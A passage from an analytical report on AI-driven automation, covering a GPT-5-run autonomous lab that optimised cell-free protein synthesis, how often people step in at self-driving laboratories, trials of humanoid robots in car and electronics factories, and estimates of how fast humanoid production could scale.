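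Juelsholt (2025) reports in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that prediction tools still often present known disordered compounds as new ordered ones, as they did for the A-Lab. Microsoft's MatterGen, for instance, predicted an ordered tantalum chromium oxide, but the compound that chemists made was disordered.

### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a loop with a much simpler measurement. It optimised cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells for each one. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the liquid that contains their protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the desired protein, plus sugars, salts, amino acids and other chemicals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that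 the ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict without many experiments.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to minimise the cost per gram of one protein that glows green. GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus calibration samples of known concentration. A validation program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, such as those with a volume outside the permitted range.

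Ginkgo's software then turned the accepted designs into instructions for its laboratory in Boston, where a track carries the plates between carts that each hold one instrument and a robot arm. The machines put 20 microlitres of liquid in each well, usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the wells glowed. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes on its hypotheses and designed the next plates.

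This happened six times in six months. People also changed the system between rounds:

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted chemical stocks to make dispensing more accurate |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the extra chemicals it wanted, and began buying them |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Afterwards, improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design |
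| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more data and a paper on the best existing mixture |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept much the same approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning with criteria written by experts, to select designs |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's announcement gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, which apparently include work outside the six rounds.

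The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram for a mixture that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The comparison uses Olsen's published figures because Smith and colleagues did not run the older mixture alongside their own.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of that saving. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. About $330 of this $393 reduction came from lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the older mixture's cost. The new mixture contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and a little over half as much DNA. Those amounts were part of the standard protocol written by Ginkgo's staff, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen them. If the yield had stayed the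 same, the lower cost per litre would have reduced the cost per gram by about 23%.

The rest of the saving came from the higher yield. GPT-5's choice of chemicals must have helped, since the yield rose despite the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA. Before it had access to Olsen's paper, GPT-5 had also suggested several cheap ingredients that turned out to be important there. But performance jumped in Round 3, when GPT-5 received its new tools and just after people had improved the lysate and DNA. No experiment separated the effects of these changes.

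### Good readings in the wrong container

Light from a glowing protein is much easier to interpret than an X-ray pattern, but the Boston measurements also had problems. In the first round, differences between copies of the same mixture sometimes exceeded 40%, which GPT-5 flagged in its notes. Ginkgo's staff found the cause at the bench. They tested the dispensing by hand, diluted some of the stocks and replaced an ingredient that tended to form solid particles. The median variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

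The shape of the container mattered more, because the reaction needs oxygen and liquid in a small well gets less of it than liquid in a wider tube. The mixture with the lowest cost per gram made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate. Among the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest yield in the plates came fifth in the tubes. The loop had therefore optimised the mixtures in plates, where the results were a poor predictor of the final ranking in tubes. People made up for this by choosing a varied set of promising mixtures and testing them by hand in tubes. The $422 figure comes from those manual tests.

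A mixture that works in wells can still be useful, especially to other automated laboratories. One of GPT-5's mixtures yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the 384-well plates, compared with about 0.25 for Olsen's, though its results varied widely between replicates. It is less certain that the improvements apply to other proteins. When the team tried one of the mixtures with 12 other proteins, it detected nine, and only six in quantities large enough to show up on a standard gel. According to ManufacturingTomorrow, the paper had not been peer reviewed when the companies announced it, and Ginkgo was already selling the improved mixture. The paper was written entirely by current or former employees of the two companies.

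### Software that checks its own data

Some newer work gives AI agents more control over measurement. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) argue that a laboratory is autonomous only if its agent can safely operate equipment unsupervised and can recognise when to ask a person. Their agent, developed in Toronto, submitted measurement jobs, interpreted the data, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, which are chemicals that remove electrons from other substances.

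It drew on mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by mass, and a diode-array detector, which records the wavelengths of light a sample absorbs. An identification that has to agree with both is less likely to be wrong than one based on a single pattern. Flagging failures is also valuable, because it can keep a bad sample from influencing later choices. However, the agent worked within limits that people had set for the campaign, and ranking oxidants is probably easier than identifying an unknown crystal in a mixture of powders.

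Other groups have deliberately kept people in the cycle. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes an experiment on catalysts that use electricity to convert carbon dioxide into other chemicals. The equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and the researchers could then inspect and edit what the statistical model had learned. They did so to add their knowledge of how molecules attach to a catalyst. *The convergent laboratory* presents this combination of human knowledge and the model, more than the automation, as the main innovation. The approach may well lead to better catalysts, but it automates less of the cycle.

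### How often people step in

The A-Lab has published how often its equipment failed, which is unusual. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the exceptions, and communication errors between devices caused the rest. The rate generally fell as the team learned what could go wrong and programmed the system to handle it.

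The 3.9% could refer to samples or to separate tasks, and each sample goes through at least five tasks. At that average rate, the 353 experiments in the 17-day campaign would have produced about 14 exceptions if the figure refers to samples and about 69 if it refers to tasks, or between one and four a day. Each exception pauses a task until a person intervenes, while the other stations keep running. For most faults, the person follows step-by-step instructions from software, rather like Cotra's workers with earpieces, but rarer faults need some thought. About 0.5% of samples were lost when their crucibles broke, and a person had to remove the pieces and tell the system what had happened.

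These figures leave out routine work. People loaded the powders, vials and crucibles before each campaign, refilled them when necessary and cleaned the X-ray sample holders. When the automatic analysis fitted a pattern badly, they also analysed it by hand.

Smith and colleagues do not report an equivalent rate for Ginkgo, but they found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had tried to make room for extra chemicals by changing a fixed volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. This figure covers only design errors that got past the validation program, not jammed robots or empty bottles. The team also had to generate twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed validation.

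The paper's list of contributions credits eight people with preparing lysate, five with preparing chemical stocks, eight with loading and unloading the equipment or doing manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely, though some names appear more than once. Others designed the DNA, wrote the robot protocols or connected the software, and an outside company produced the DNA in bulk. OpenAI acknowledges that improving protocols and handling chemicals still required human oversight. The laboratory depended on a good deal of skilled preparation, even though a person did not have to approve each mixture.

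Some of these people could work remotely. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) is about using teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, to deal with faults. Teleoperation would save travel and perhaps let one technician look after several laboratories, but it would not lower the intervention rate.

### Why liquids are easier than machines

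Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 160 different mixtures a day on average, usually in four copies, while the A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. Much of the difference comes from using plates of a standard size. Every robot arm, incubator and light reader in the laboratory can handle them, and the position of each well is known in advance, so one type of holder serves tens of thousands of different experiments. The software changes a mixture by changing a list of volumes, and no one has to make a new gripper or fixture.

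Some kinds of error also matter less with liquids. A drop does not need to be oriented, takes the shape of its well and mixes with what is already there. One machine can fill hundreds of wells in a single operation, and they all incubate together. A failed mixture wastes 20 microlitres and does not block the ones beside it. Different liquids still need different treatment, and Ginkgo used several kinds of dispenser to handle thick liquids and very small volumes.

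Powders are harder to handle because they differ in density, hardness, particle size and how easily they flow. The A-Lab avoids part of the problem by turning the mixed powders into a slurry that a pipette can move. After heating, though, each sample is a solid again, and the robots have to grind it, pour it through a mesh and flatten it.

An assembled machine has few of these advantages. Its parts come in many shapes, and each has to be fitted at a particular angle and in a particular order. A new design may need new fixtures, and one misplaced part can make the rest impossible to fit. The parts also have to be made first, whereas GPT-5's chemicals came ready to dispense. A single reading is rarely enough to judge the result, as with Huang's robot joint. A standard connector or a common set of parts could give machine builders some of the benefits of a standard plate, as the cubes did for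 the mother robot, but it would also narrow the choice of designs.

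## Humanoid robots at work in factories

In factories full of fixed machines, people still do the scattered jobs between them, such as emptying a mixed bin, loading a press or carrying a basket to the next line. Few of these jobs would justify the cost of a dedicated machine, so companies hope that one kind of robot, with hands and the ability to move around, could do many of them.

The main reason to give such a robot a human shape is that existing factories were built for people. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on humanoids in the car industry, most car plants suit people's height, reach and walking routes, and rebuilding one for conventional automation often costs more than the machine itself. Another reason is that the work often changes. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in Chinese factories a fixed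 arm can complete a cycle in as little as 10 seconds. But at smaller firms, where lines often switch processes, the arm can't adapt directly after a tool change, so people still load the machines by hand.

Allison Okamura, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, says that someone designing a factory from scratch would use more specialised robots, which would be cheaper and more accurate than humanoids (Tuddenham, 2026, *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*). Several of the "humanoids" now on trial have wheels instead of legs. An industry without people would need robots that can handle unexpected jobs, but it might need human-shaped ones only while it used buildings made for people.

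### How the robots learn a job

A humanoid robot's controller receives camera images and joint positions, and sends commands to the motors many times a second. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by teleoperation, and a neural network learns which commands to give in each situation. Videos of people at work are much more plentiful than such demonstrations, but they don't record how hard a hand pressed or which commands would make a robot reproduce the movement. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries many movements, usually in simulation, and training favours the ones that succeed.

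Reinforcement learning works well for walking and balance, where the physics is fairly easy to simulate. Timothy B. Lee says in his conversation with Cotra that, as he understands it, dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is difficult because it takes exactly the right force. When a robot learns by imitation instead, a small error can put its hand in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. The next command is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up.

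Robots in factories meet many situations that their training did not cover. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, robots at first could not hold the parts steadily. It took about 15,000 practice grasps, with engineers repeatedly adjusting the grip force and the model, to fix this. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past then caused further trouble. City News Service reports that simulation alone brings a model to a score of 30 to 60, and data from training grounds to about 80. Only data from the production line brought the success rate above 98%. These scores are rough, but they suggest that a robot's laboratory results are a poor guide to its performance in a factory.

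By the same account, training a general-purpose model takes tens of millions of hours of data from robots interacting with real objects, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. Factory pilots are partly a way to collect more.

People also still define the robot's tasks. Engineers from Agility Robotics, in Oregon, map each site before the company's robot, Digit, starts work there. They set up each task as a workflow that specifies what to pick up, where to pick it up and where to put it down. An AI coding agent could probably write these workflows. Without such an agent, an engineer would have to return every time the product or the layout changed.

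### One job at BMW

The most detailed record of a humanoid in a car plant comes from Figure AI, a Californian start-up whose Figure 02 robots worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A robot took three sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and conventional robot arms then welded them together. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. BMW Group (2026) confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, but says the deployment lasted ten months, whereas Figure AI says eleven.

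The company's early claims went well beyond this. In February 2025, its founder, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at any given time, and that until some time in March it only practised outside production hours. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports two robots in the whole project. Their 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for a single robot.

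Centrum.cz calculates from the parts and hours that the robot handled about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. It adds that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with people, so outsiders can't judge whether this is fast. Figure itself required the robot to finish a cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, but the robot's running time averaged 150 seconds per cycle. At the required pace, 30,000 cycles would have taken 700 hours. The other 550 hours may include early tests or time spent waiting for the welding arms, so the average doesn't show how fast the robot moved.

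Figure gives reliability targets but not results. It wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and to work every shift without a person having to pause or reset it. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a 1% error rate would mean about four bad loads per shift. The robot would have to correct these itself to avoid an intervention. According to Centrum.cz, the people around the robot moved between tasks and dealt with anything outside its assignment.

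In June 2026, BMW announced that the next model, Figure 03, would start a harder job at the same plant. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to pick them out and arrange them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. Figure has added touch sensors and palm cameras to the robot's hands. The announcement contains no results because it came at the start of the project.

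### Baskets in South Carolina and servers in Houston

Digit has a simpler job at a South Carolina plant owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. It carries 25-pound (11 kg) baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, which takes about a minute. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that Digit works two four-hour shifts a day and recharges between them. It can't detect people nearby, so it has to stay behind a plexiglass barrier. The worker who used to carry the baskets is now a supervisor.

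Agility says a Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the plant pays $20. Tuddenham puts the rental price at about $30 an hour. It is unclear whether either amount includes the cost of the people who set up, watch and repair the robots. Neither company has disclosed how many Digits work at Schaeffler. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) estimates that about 75 Digits are in service at nine customers' sites and that they have run for more than 65,000 hours. That is over 50 times Figure's total at BMW, but running hours don't measure how often people had to help.

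Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask how long a robot works between unplanned interventions and how much of a shift it completes without teleoperation. It says no company likes to volunteer these numbers.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, chose a job that combines assembly with carrying. The company would put "fewer than 10" humanoids on a line for NVIDIA AI servers in Houston in mid-April 2026, one of its engineers said in *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026). At a trade show, its wheeled robots moved parts and fastened screws, using grippers that engineers plan to swap for different tasks. Foxconn trains the robots in simulation and then on site. The engineer had no timeline for harder tasks, and the company declined to say more about the size of the deployment. AI models run on these servers, so the robots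 would help make AI hardware, though only at the last stage.

### What the Chinese plants report

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, has probably sold more humanoids for industry than any Western company. It told Tuddenham it sold over 500 in 2025. Its Walker S2 can load and unload boxes, sort parts, check quality and change its own battery. The robot costs about $180,000 to buy or $5,000 a month to lease. Leasing it for one eight-hour shift on 22 days a month costs about $28 an hour, so the lease is cheap only if the robot works longer hours than a person would.

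According to IIoT World, UBTECH's customers include BYD, Geely and FAW-Volkswagen's Qingdao plant, and its orders total more than 800 million yuan, or about $112 million. At the price above, that would buy roughly 620 robots. Sales and order figures don't show how many hours the robots work or how many parts they handle in the car plants. The listed uses also include data-collection centres, so some of the robots may be producing training data instead of car parts.

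Worldwide, too, more humanoids have been sold than are working in factories. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that a McKinsey consultant told the Wall Street Journal about 200 were working in factories. UBTECH alone had sold more than twice that number for industrial use. Unitree, another Chinese company, sold over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but its prospectus classes only about 9% of them as going to real industrial applications. Universities and research institutes bought most of the rest.

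Two other Chinese plants give better evidence about the work itself. At ZhaoFeng, 15 robots made by Leju Robotics load and unload more than ten types of part. In a year they ran for about 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. The 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots, because about 60 parts an hour fits a single robot's cycle time of 35 to 40 seconds plus some pauses. If so, each robot worked less than two weeks of eight-hour shifts that year. A skilled worker needs about 15 seconds per cycle, which the plant aims to match next.

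Xiaomi is also trying out humanoids in its car factory. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that they succeed 98% of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts on both sides. This is one percentage point behind people, so the robots fail about twice as often. They succeed 90% of the time at sorting covers for centre consoles and folding bins, which is too low for a line without people unless the robots can detect their mistakes and try again.

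### Plans for later years

Many announcements concern work that robots have not yet started. BMW Group first tested AEON, a wheeled robot from Hexagon Robotics, in Leipzig in December 2025 and scheduled a pilot there from the summer of 2026. *BMW Aktie*, an article for investors, reports that the pilot was running in battery assembly near the end of 2026, but that BMW had not confirmed a move to regular production. Volvo is training the same robot to place components in two fixtures at its plant in Ghent, Belgium. Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* reports that the robot was still in training and validation in late November.

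Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, has the largest plan. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* describes a schedule in which the robots start by sorting parts and do not begin assembly until two years later. The table also includes Renault's plan, reported by Centrum.cz, and an agreement between Schaeffler and the British start-up Humanoid, reported in UKTN's *Humanoid signs deal with Schaeffler to deploy thousands of human-like robots* (2026).

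| Company | Robot | What it plans | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | Calvin | 10 robots in use, then 350 a year later | End of 2026 and 2027 |
| Schaeffler | Humanoid's robots | First phase at two German sites, including box handling | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Volvo | AEON | Assigned work on the production line | Mid-2027 |
| Hyundai | Atlas | Putting parts in order for assembly | From 2028 |
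| Hyundai | Atlas | Assembling vehicle components | By 2030 |
| Schaeffler | Digit | Hundreds of robots in the United States and Europe | By 2030 |

Apart from Hyundai's goal for 2030, these plans mostly involve moving parts to where someone else needs them. Renault's 35-fold increase within a year is especially ambitious, since the company says human dexterity and quick decision-making remain irreplaceable.

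### Do humanoids build humanoids?

Fixed robots at FANUC and Yaskawa already help to make other robots, but there is much less evidence that humanoids do. Interesting Engineering reports that Figure had built more than 350 Figure 03s at its own factory by April 2026, and that UBTECH's thousandth Walker S2 came off the line in late December 2025. Agibot, a company in Shanghai, had made 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). These counts of finished robots don't show which steps, if any, other humanoids performed.

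Apptronik, a Texan company, still makes its robots at pilot scale and has not published a count. It has partnered with the contract manufacturer Jabil to build more of them. Agile Robots, which makes its humanoid in Germany, told Tuddenham and Sahota that it was testing the robot in its own production, but didn't specify the job.

The robots' known skills suggest that they could bring parts to the line there, sort them, load fixtures and perhaps drive some of the screws. Wiring is much harder. City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to assemble wiring harnesses, weld, paint or polish in car production for at least another eight years. A humanoid has wires running through moving joints in very little space, so assembling one probably takes more dexterity than any humanoid has yet shown in a factory.

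Hyundai aims to be making 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028, but expects Atlas to assemble vehicle components only by 2030. Unless robots are easier to assemble than car components, people and fixed machines would have to do most of the assembly in the first robot factories.

Designers could make the job easier, as Tesla did when it replaced many body parts with a few castings. Figure 02's forearm failed more often at BMW than any other part of the robot. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating, and it contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For Figure 03, engineers removed that board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. They did this to improve reliability, but it also leaves fewer awkward parts to install. Figure's engineers used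 test results from the factory to make these changes to the next robot.

### Brains, hands and repairs

Humanoids may do so few jobs because their software can't make good use of their bodies, or because the bodies aren't good enough. Cotra leans towards the first explanation, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better models could make existing robots much more useful.

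Lee puts more weight on the body. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and he thinks no humanoid on sale comes close. Clara Collier, their moderator, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that any existing sensor could record the signals people rely on when they handle things. If Brooks is right, the two explanations overlap, because a lack of good sensors also means a lack of data from which the software could learn touch. Collier also gave the usual reply that robots can make up for a missing sense in other ways. Cars with poorer vision than a person's use lidar and radar, and a robot's hand might add infrared to its pressure sensors.

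Teleoperation can help separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. Suppose a skilled worker does a job in 15 seconds by hand and in 20 seconds when controlling the robot, while the robot needs 40 seconds on its own. The body then accounts for at most 5 of the 25 lost seconds, and the software for the other 20. If the worker also needed 40 seconds through the robot, or could not do the job at all, better software alone would probably not help much. An operator's success shows that the body is good enough for that task, but a failure may be due to the teleoperation equipment, because operators often can't feel what the robot touches and may have to cope with a delay.

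None of the deployments above includes such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect. Tuddenham warns manufacturers that people secretly or openly control many humanoids in demonstrations. This is a problem for buyers who want autonomous robots, but it supports Cotra, because the robots' bodies could evidently do what the demonstrations showed. Likewise, if a robot learns a skill from teleoperated examples, an operator must first have performed that skill with the same body. But companies choose which tasks to demonstrate and can leave out the failures, so this is weak evidence about the hardest jobs.

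Novares, a French maker of plastic car parts, tested two Unitree G1-D robots near Madrid for three months. A reporter for Le Café du Geek timed one of them moving parts from a conveyor to a crate (*On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*). It took about 15 seconds per part, at least three times as long as a worker. The arm moved quickly and precisely, but the robot stood still for several seconds between parts while it analysed the scene. Faster software would remove those pauses, but matching a worker would require saving at least 10 of the 15 seconds, so the robot may also need to move faster.

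The second robot carried full crates about ten metres and stacked them on a pallet. Its two grippers were not well suited to crates, which tilted when it lifted them, but it made up for this with better control, adjusting its movements and gently pushing each crate into line after putting it down. Something similar seems to have happened at ZhaoFeng, where grasps were unsteady until training and adjustments to the grip raised the success rate above 98%. For carrying and loading, the evidence mostly favours Cotra.

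It doesn't show that the same hands could route a cable or assemble a thin-walled gear. Okamura says robot hands need smaller, cheaper and more accurate actuators and sensors. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Tuddenham that companies first need more data and much more reliable robots. Investors seem to be funding work on both problems. City News Service reports that money has moved away from complete humanoids and joint modules towards dexterous hands, touch sensors and AI models.

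Views on timing are just as divided. Matt Culver, a mechanical engineer who calls hardware the limiting factor, thinks mass deployment is more than two years away. Goldberg, who stresses data, doubts it will happen even within ten years, although people often assume that software problems are quicker to solve than hardware ones.

Lee's other objection is that robots may wear out too quickly, which teleoperation can't test. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, good software won't make it worth buying. People can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee thinks steel and plastic may never match this durability, just as engineers have built fast aircraft but nothing that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird.

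The factory records are too short to settle this. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" in 1,250 hours, but a full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year. City News Service reports that the time between failures at ZhaoFeng meets the required standard, but doesn't give the number. Batteries also limit the robots. Tuddenham cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that they run for up to two hours per charge. However, Digit manages four-hour shifts, and the Walker S2 gets around the limit by changing batteries.

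Without people, robots would also have to repair each other. A robot that can only carry baskets could take a broken one to a workshop, but repairing it would mean handling small connectors, cables and motors in tight spaces. On Figure 02, the part that failed most often was also one of the most tightly packed. If robots couldn't make such repairs as fast as new faults appeared, the number of working robots would shrink.

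## How quickly robots could be produced

A robot workforce can grow only if factories build robots faster than old ones wear out. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. In their report for Epoch AI, they examine how fast output could rise if robots suddenly became much more useful. They assume that robots learn to do most manual work, and that demand surges from the end of 2027 and makes money almost unlimited. People would still design the robots, run the factories and do the assembly. The estimates leave out any help from the robots themselves, which would matter only once many capable ones were in use.

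### Three ways to estimate output

One way to estimate how quickly robot production could grow is to look at other products for which demand jumped, mostly in wars. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

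Output of quadrupeds (four-legged robots) has been doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that annual factor by 1.4 gives 3.2, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière estimate 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones, whose output has been growing more slowly.

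The 10–16 month figure does not apply to humanoid robots, whose output has been doubling every 6 months. The report assumes that this doubling time lengthens to 9 months by the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of wartime-style acceleration would then raise production to 10–30 million a year.

It is hard to tell whether these comparisons are too optimistic. Wartime governments could order car plants to make tanks, and the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product on the list.

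Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take 6–9 months to build, based on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries, they estimate that a new factory would take two years or more, while converting an existing car plant would take 6–10 months. Producing ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, equivalent to roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

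That staffing figure may be much too low. The floor space estimate is based on Agility Robotics' factory, RoboFab, and assumes it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes 150 to 500 a year. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. If they made 6,000 robots a year, making ten million a year at the same ratio would take about 800,000 people. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but nobody has run one yet.

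Components set the tightest limit. The humanoid in the report's parts list has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, two kinds of gearbox used in heavily loaded joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Current expansion plans could raise that to 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by 2030. In a surge, reducer output might grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year, though the report's overall estimate is a little lower.

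| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output at the end of 2030, after a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 3–8 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from the historical comparison alone |
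| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The range for arms comes from applying Denain and Rivière's 10–16 months to output of just under 700,000 at the end of 2027, and is not their own estimate. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so that row is a poor guide to how many machines could work in a factory.

Extending the recent trend in humanoid production would give about 75 million robots a year by 2031, far more than the report forecasts even after a surge. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

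### Made, shipped and working

Robot production has not begun to surge. Zhan Kun, who runs the supply chain at Agibot, told the Shanghai Municipal Government's website that the main limit on large-scale use of robots is finding profitable work for them, not manufacturing capacity.

Even the number of humanoids sold is uncertain. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000 worldwide, while Bank of America estimated 18,000. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ more. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. But the head of a Chinese industry body, quoted in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in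 H1 amid factory push* (2026), claimed more than 40,000 for China alone.

Small robots may explain most of the difference. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months, of which 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Adding the 15,202 smaller ones to Counterpoint's total would raise it to about 37,000.

| Maker | Made | Shipped or sold | Put to industrial work |
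|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot | 15,000 in total by June 2026, 20,000 by September | 5,168 in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | Over 1,000 in industry, shops and services together |
| Unitree | About 11,000 of one model by May 2026 | Over 5,500 in 2025, over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | About 9% of 2025 sales |
| UBTECH | 1,000 of its Walker S2 by December 2025 | About 1,000 in 2025, 921 full-size in the first half of 2026 | No total published |
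| Tesla | No figure published | No outside deliveries yet | None confirmed from the new line |

Agibot's total for September comes from Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The figures for Agibot's working robots and Unitree's production come from HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026). Unitree's sales for 2025 exclude wheeled models. Omdia, the research firm behind the lower 2025 total, credits Unitree with only 4,200.

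Agibot has shipped nearly all the robots it has made, but far fewer are at work. It shipped roughly 4,600 in the third quarter of 2026, judging by the market share in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), which brings its shipments since the start of 2025 to about 19,500. In mid-2026, when it had made 15,000 robots, it claimed only a little over a thousand in industry, shops and services. Many of the others went to entertainers, researchers and centres that collect training data. Agibot also needed about four months to get its first workstation running at a tablet factory, though later ones took one to two weeks.

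Counterpoint estimates that 13% of the robots shipped by all makers in the first half of 2026 were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. ITHome reports that in December Counterpoint still considered these uses to be at the proof-of-concept stage. Counterpoint expects makers to ship over 50,000 robots in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, so growth is still close to the pace that Denain and Rivière assumed before any surge.

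Tesla has the most ambitious target. It began making its Optimus humanoid at Fremont in October 2026, and Elon Musk wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is about a million a year, five times the world output Denain and Rivière expect by then. The first robots will collect training data before they do any factory work, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), and Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026). Musk told investors that Optimus still needs better AI, greater mechanical reliability and a longer working life, and that other companies should expect deliveries only around the end of 2027.

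### Gears and screws

The parts of a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey, and actuators make up 40% to 60% of that. The gearbox accounts for 30% to 50% of an actuator's cost, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. These estimates imply that gearboxes make up 12% to 30% of the total parts cost.

McKinsey is more worried about planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, than about reducers. Few companies make the screws, and designers have few substitutes. Denain and Rivière calculate that the current screw supply would be enough for 1.5 million humanoids a year, three times as many as the supply of planetary reducers would allow. The two rankings are compatible because Denain and Rivière measure current production, while McKinsey considers how hard it would be to make more. Force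 sensors could also run short, since makers have to calibrate them precisely and have automated little of that work.

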